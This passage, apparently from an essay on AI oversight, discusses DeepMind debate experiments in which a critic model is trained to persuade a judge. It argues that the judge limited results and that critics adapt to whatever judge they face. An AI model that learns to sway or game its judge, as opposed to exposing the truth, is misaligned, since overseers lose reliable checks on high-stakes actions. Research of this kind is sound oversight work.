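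The DeepMind experiments suggest that the judge limited how well debate worked. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. It improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. The critic might have performed better with a judge trained to respond to good evidence.

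Training a judge requires examples with known answers, which are easy to find in mathematics and programming but scarce for harmful agent actions. A judge trained on math might do poorly on questions about a user's consent. Critics would also adapt to the new judge if training continued, as they did to the old one. Better-trained judges could make debate worth running on high-stakes actions, but so far this possibility justifies more experiments, not deployment.
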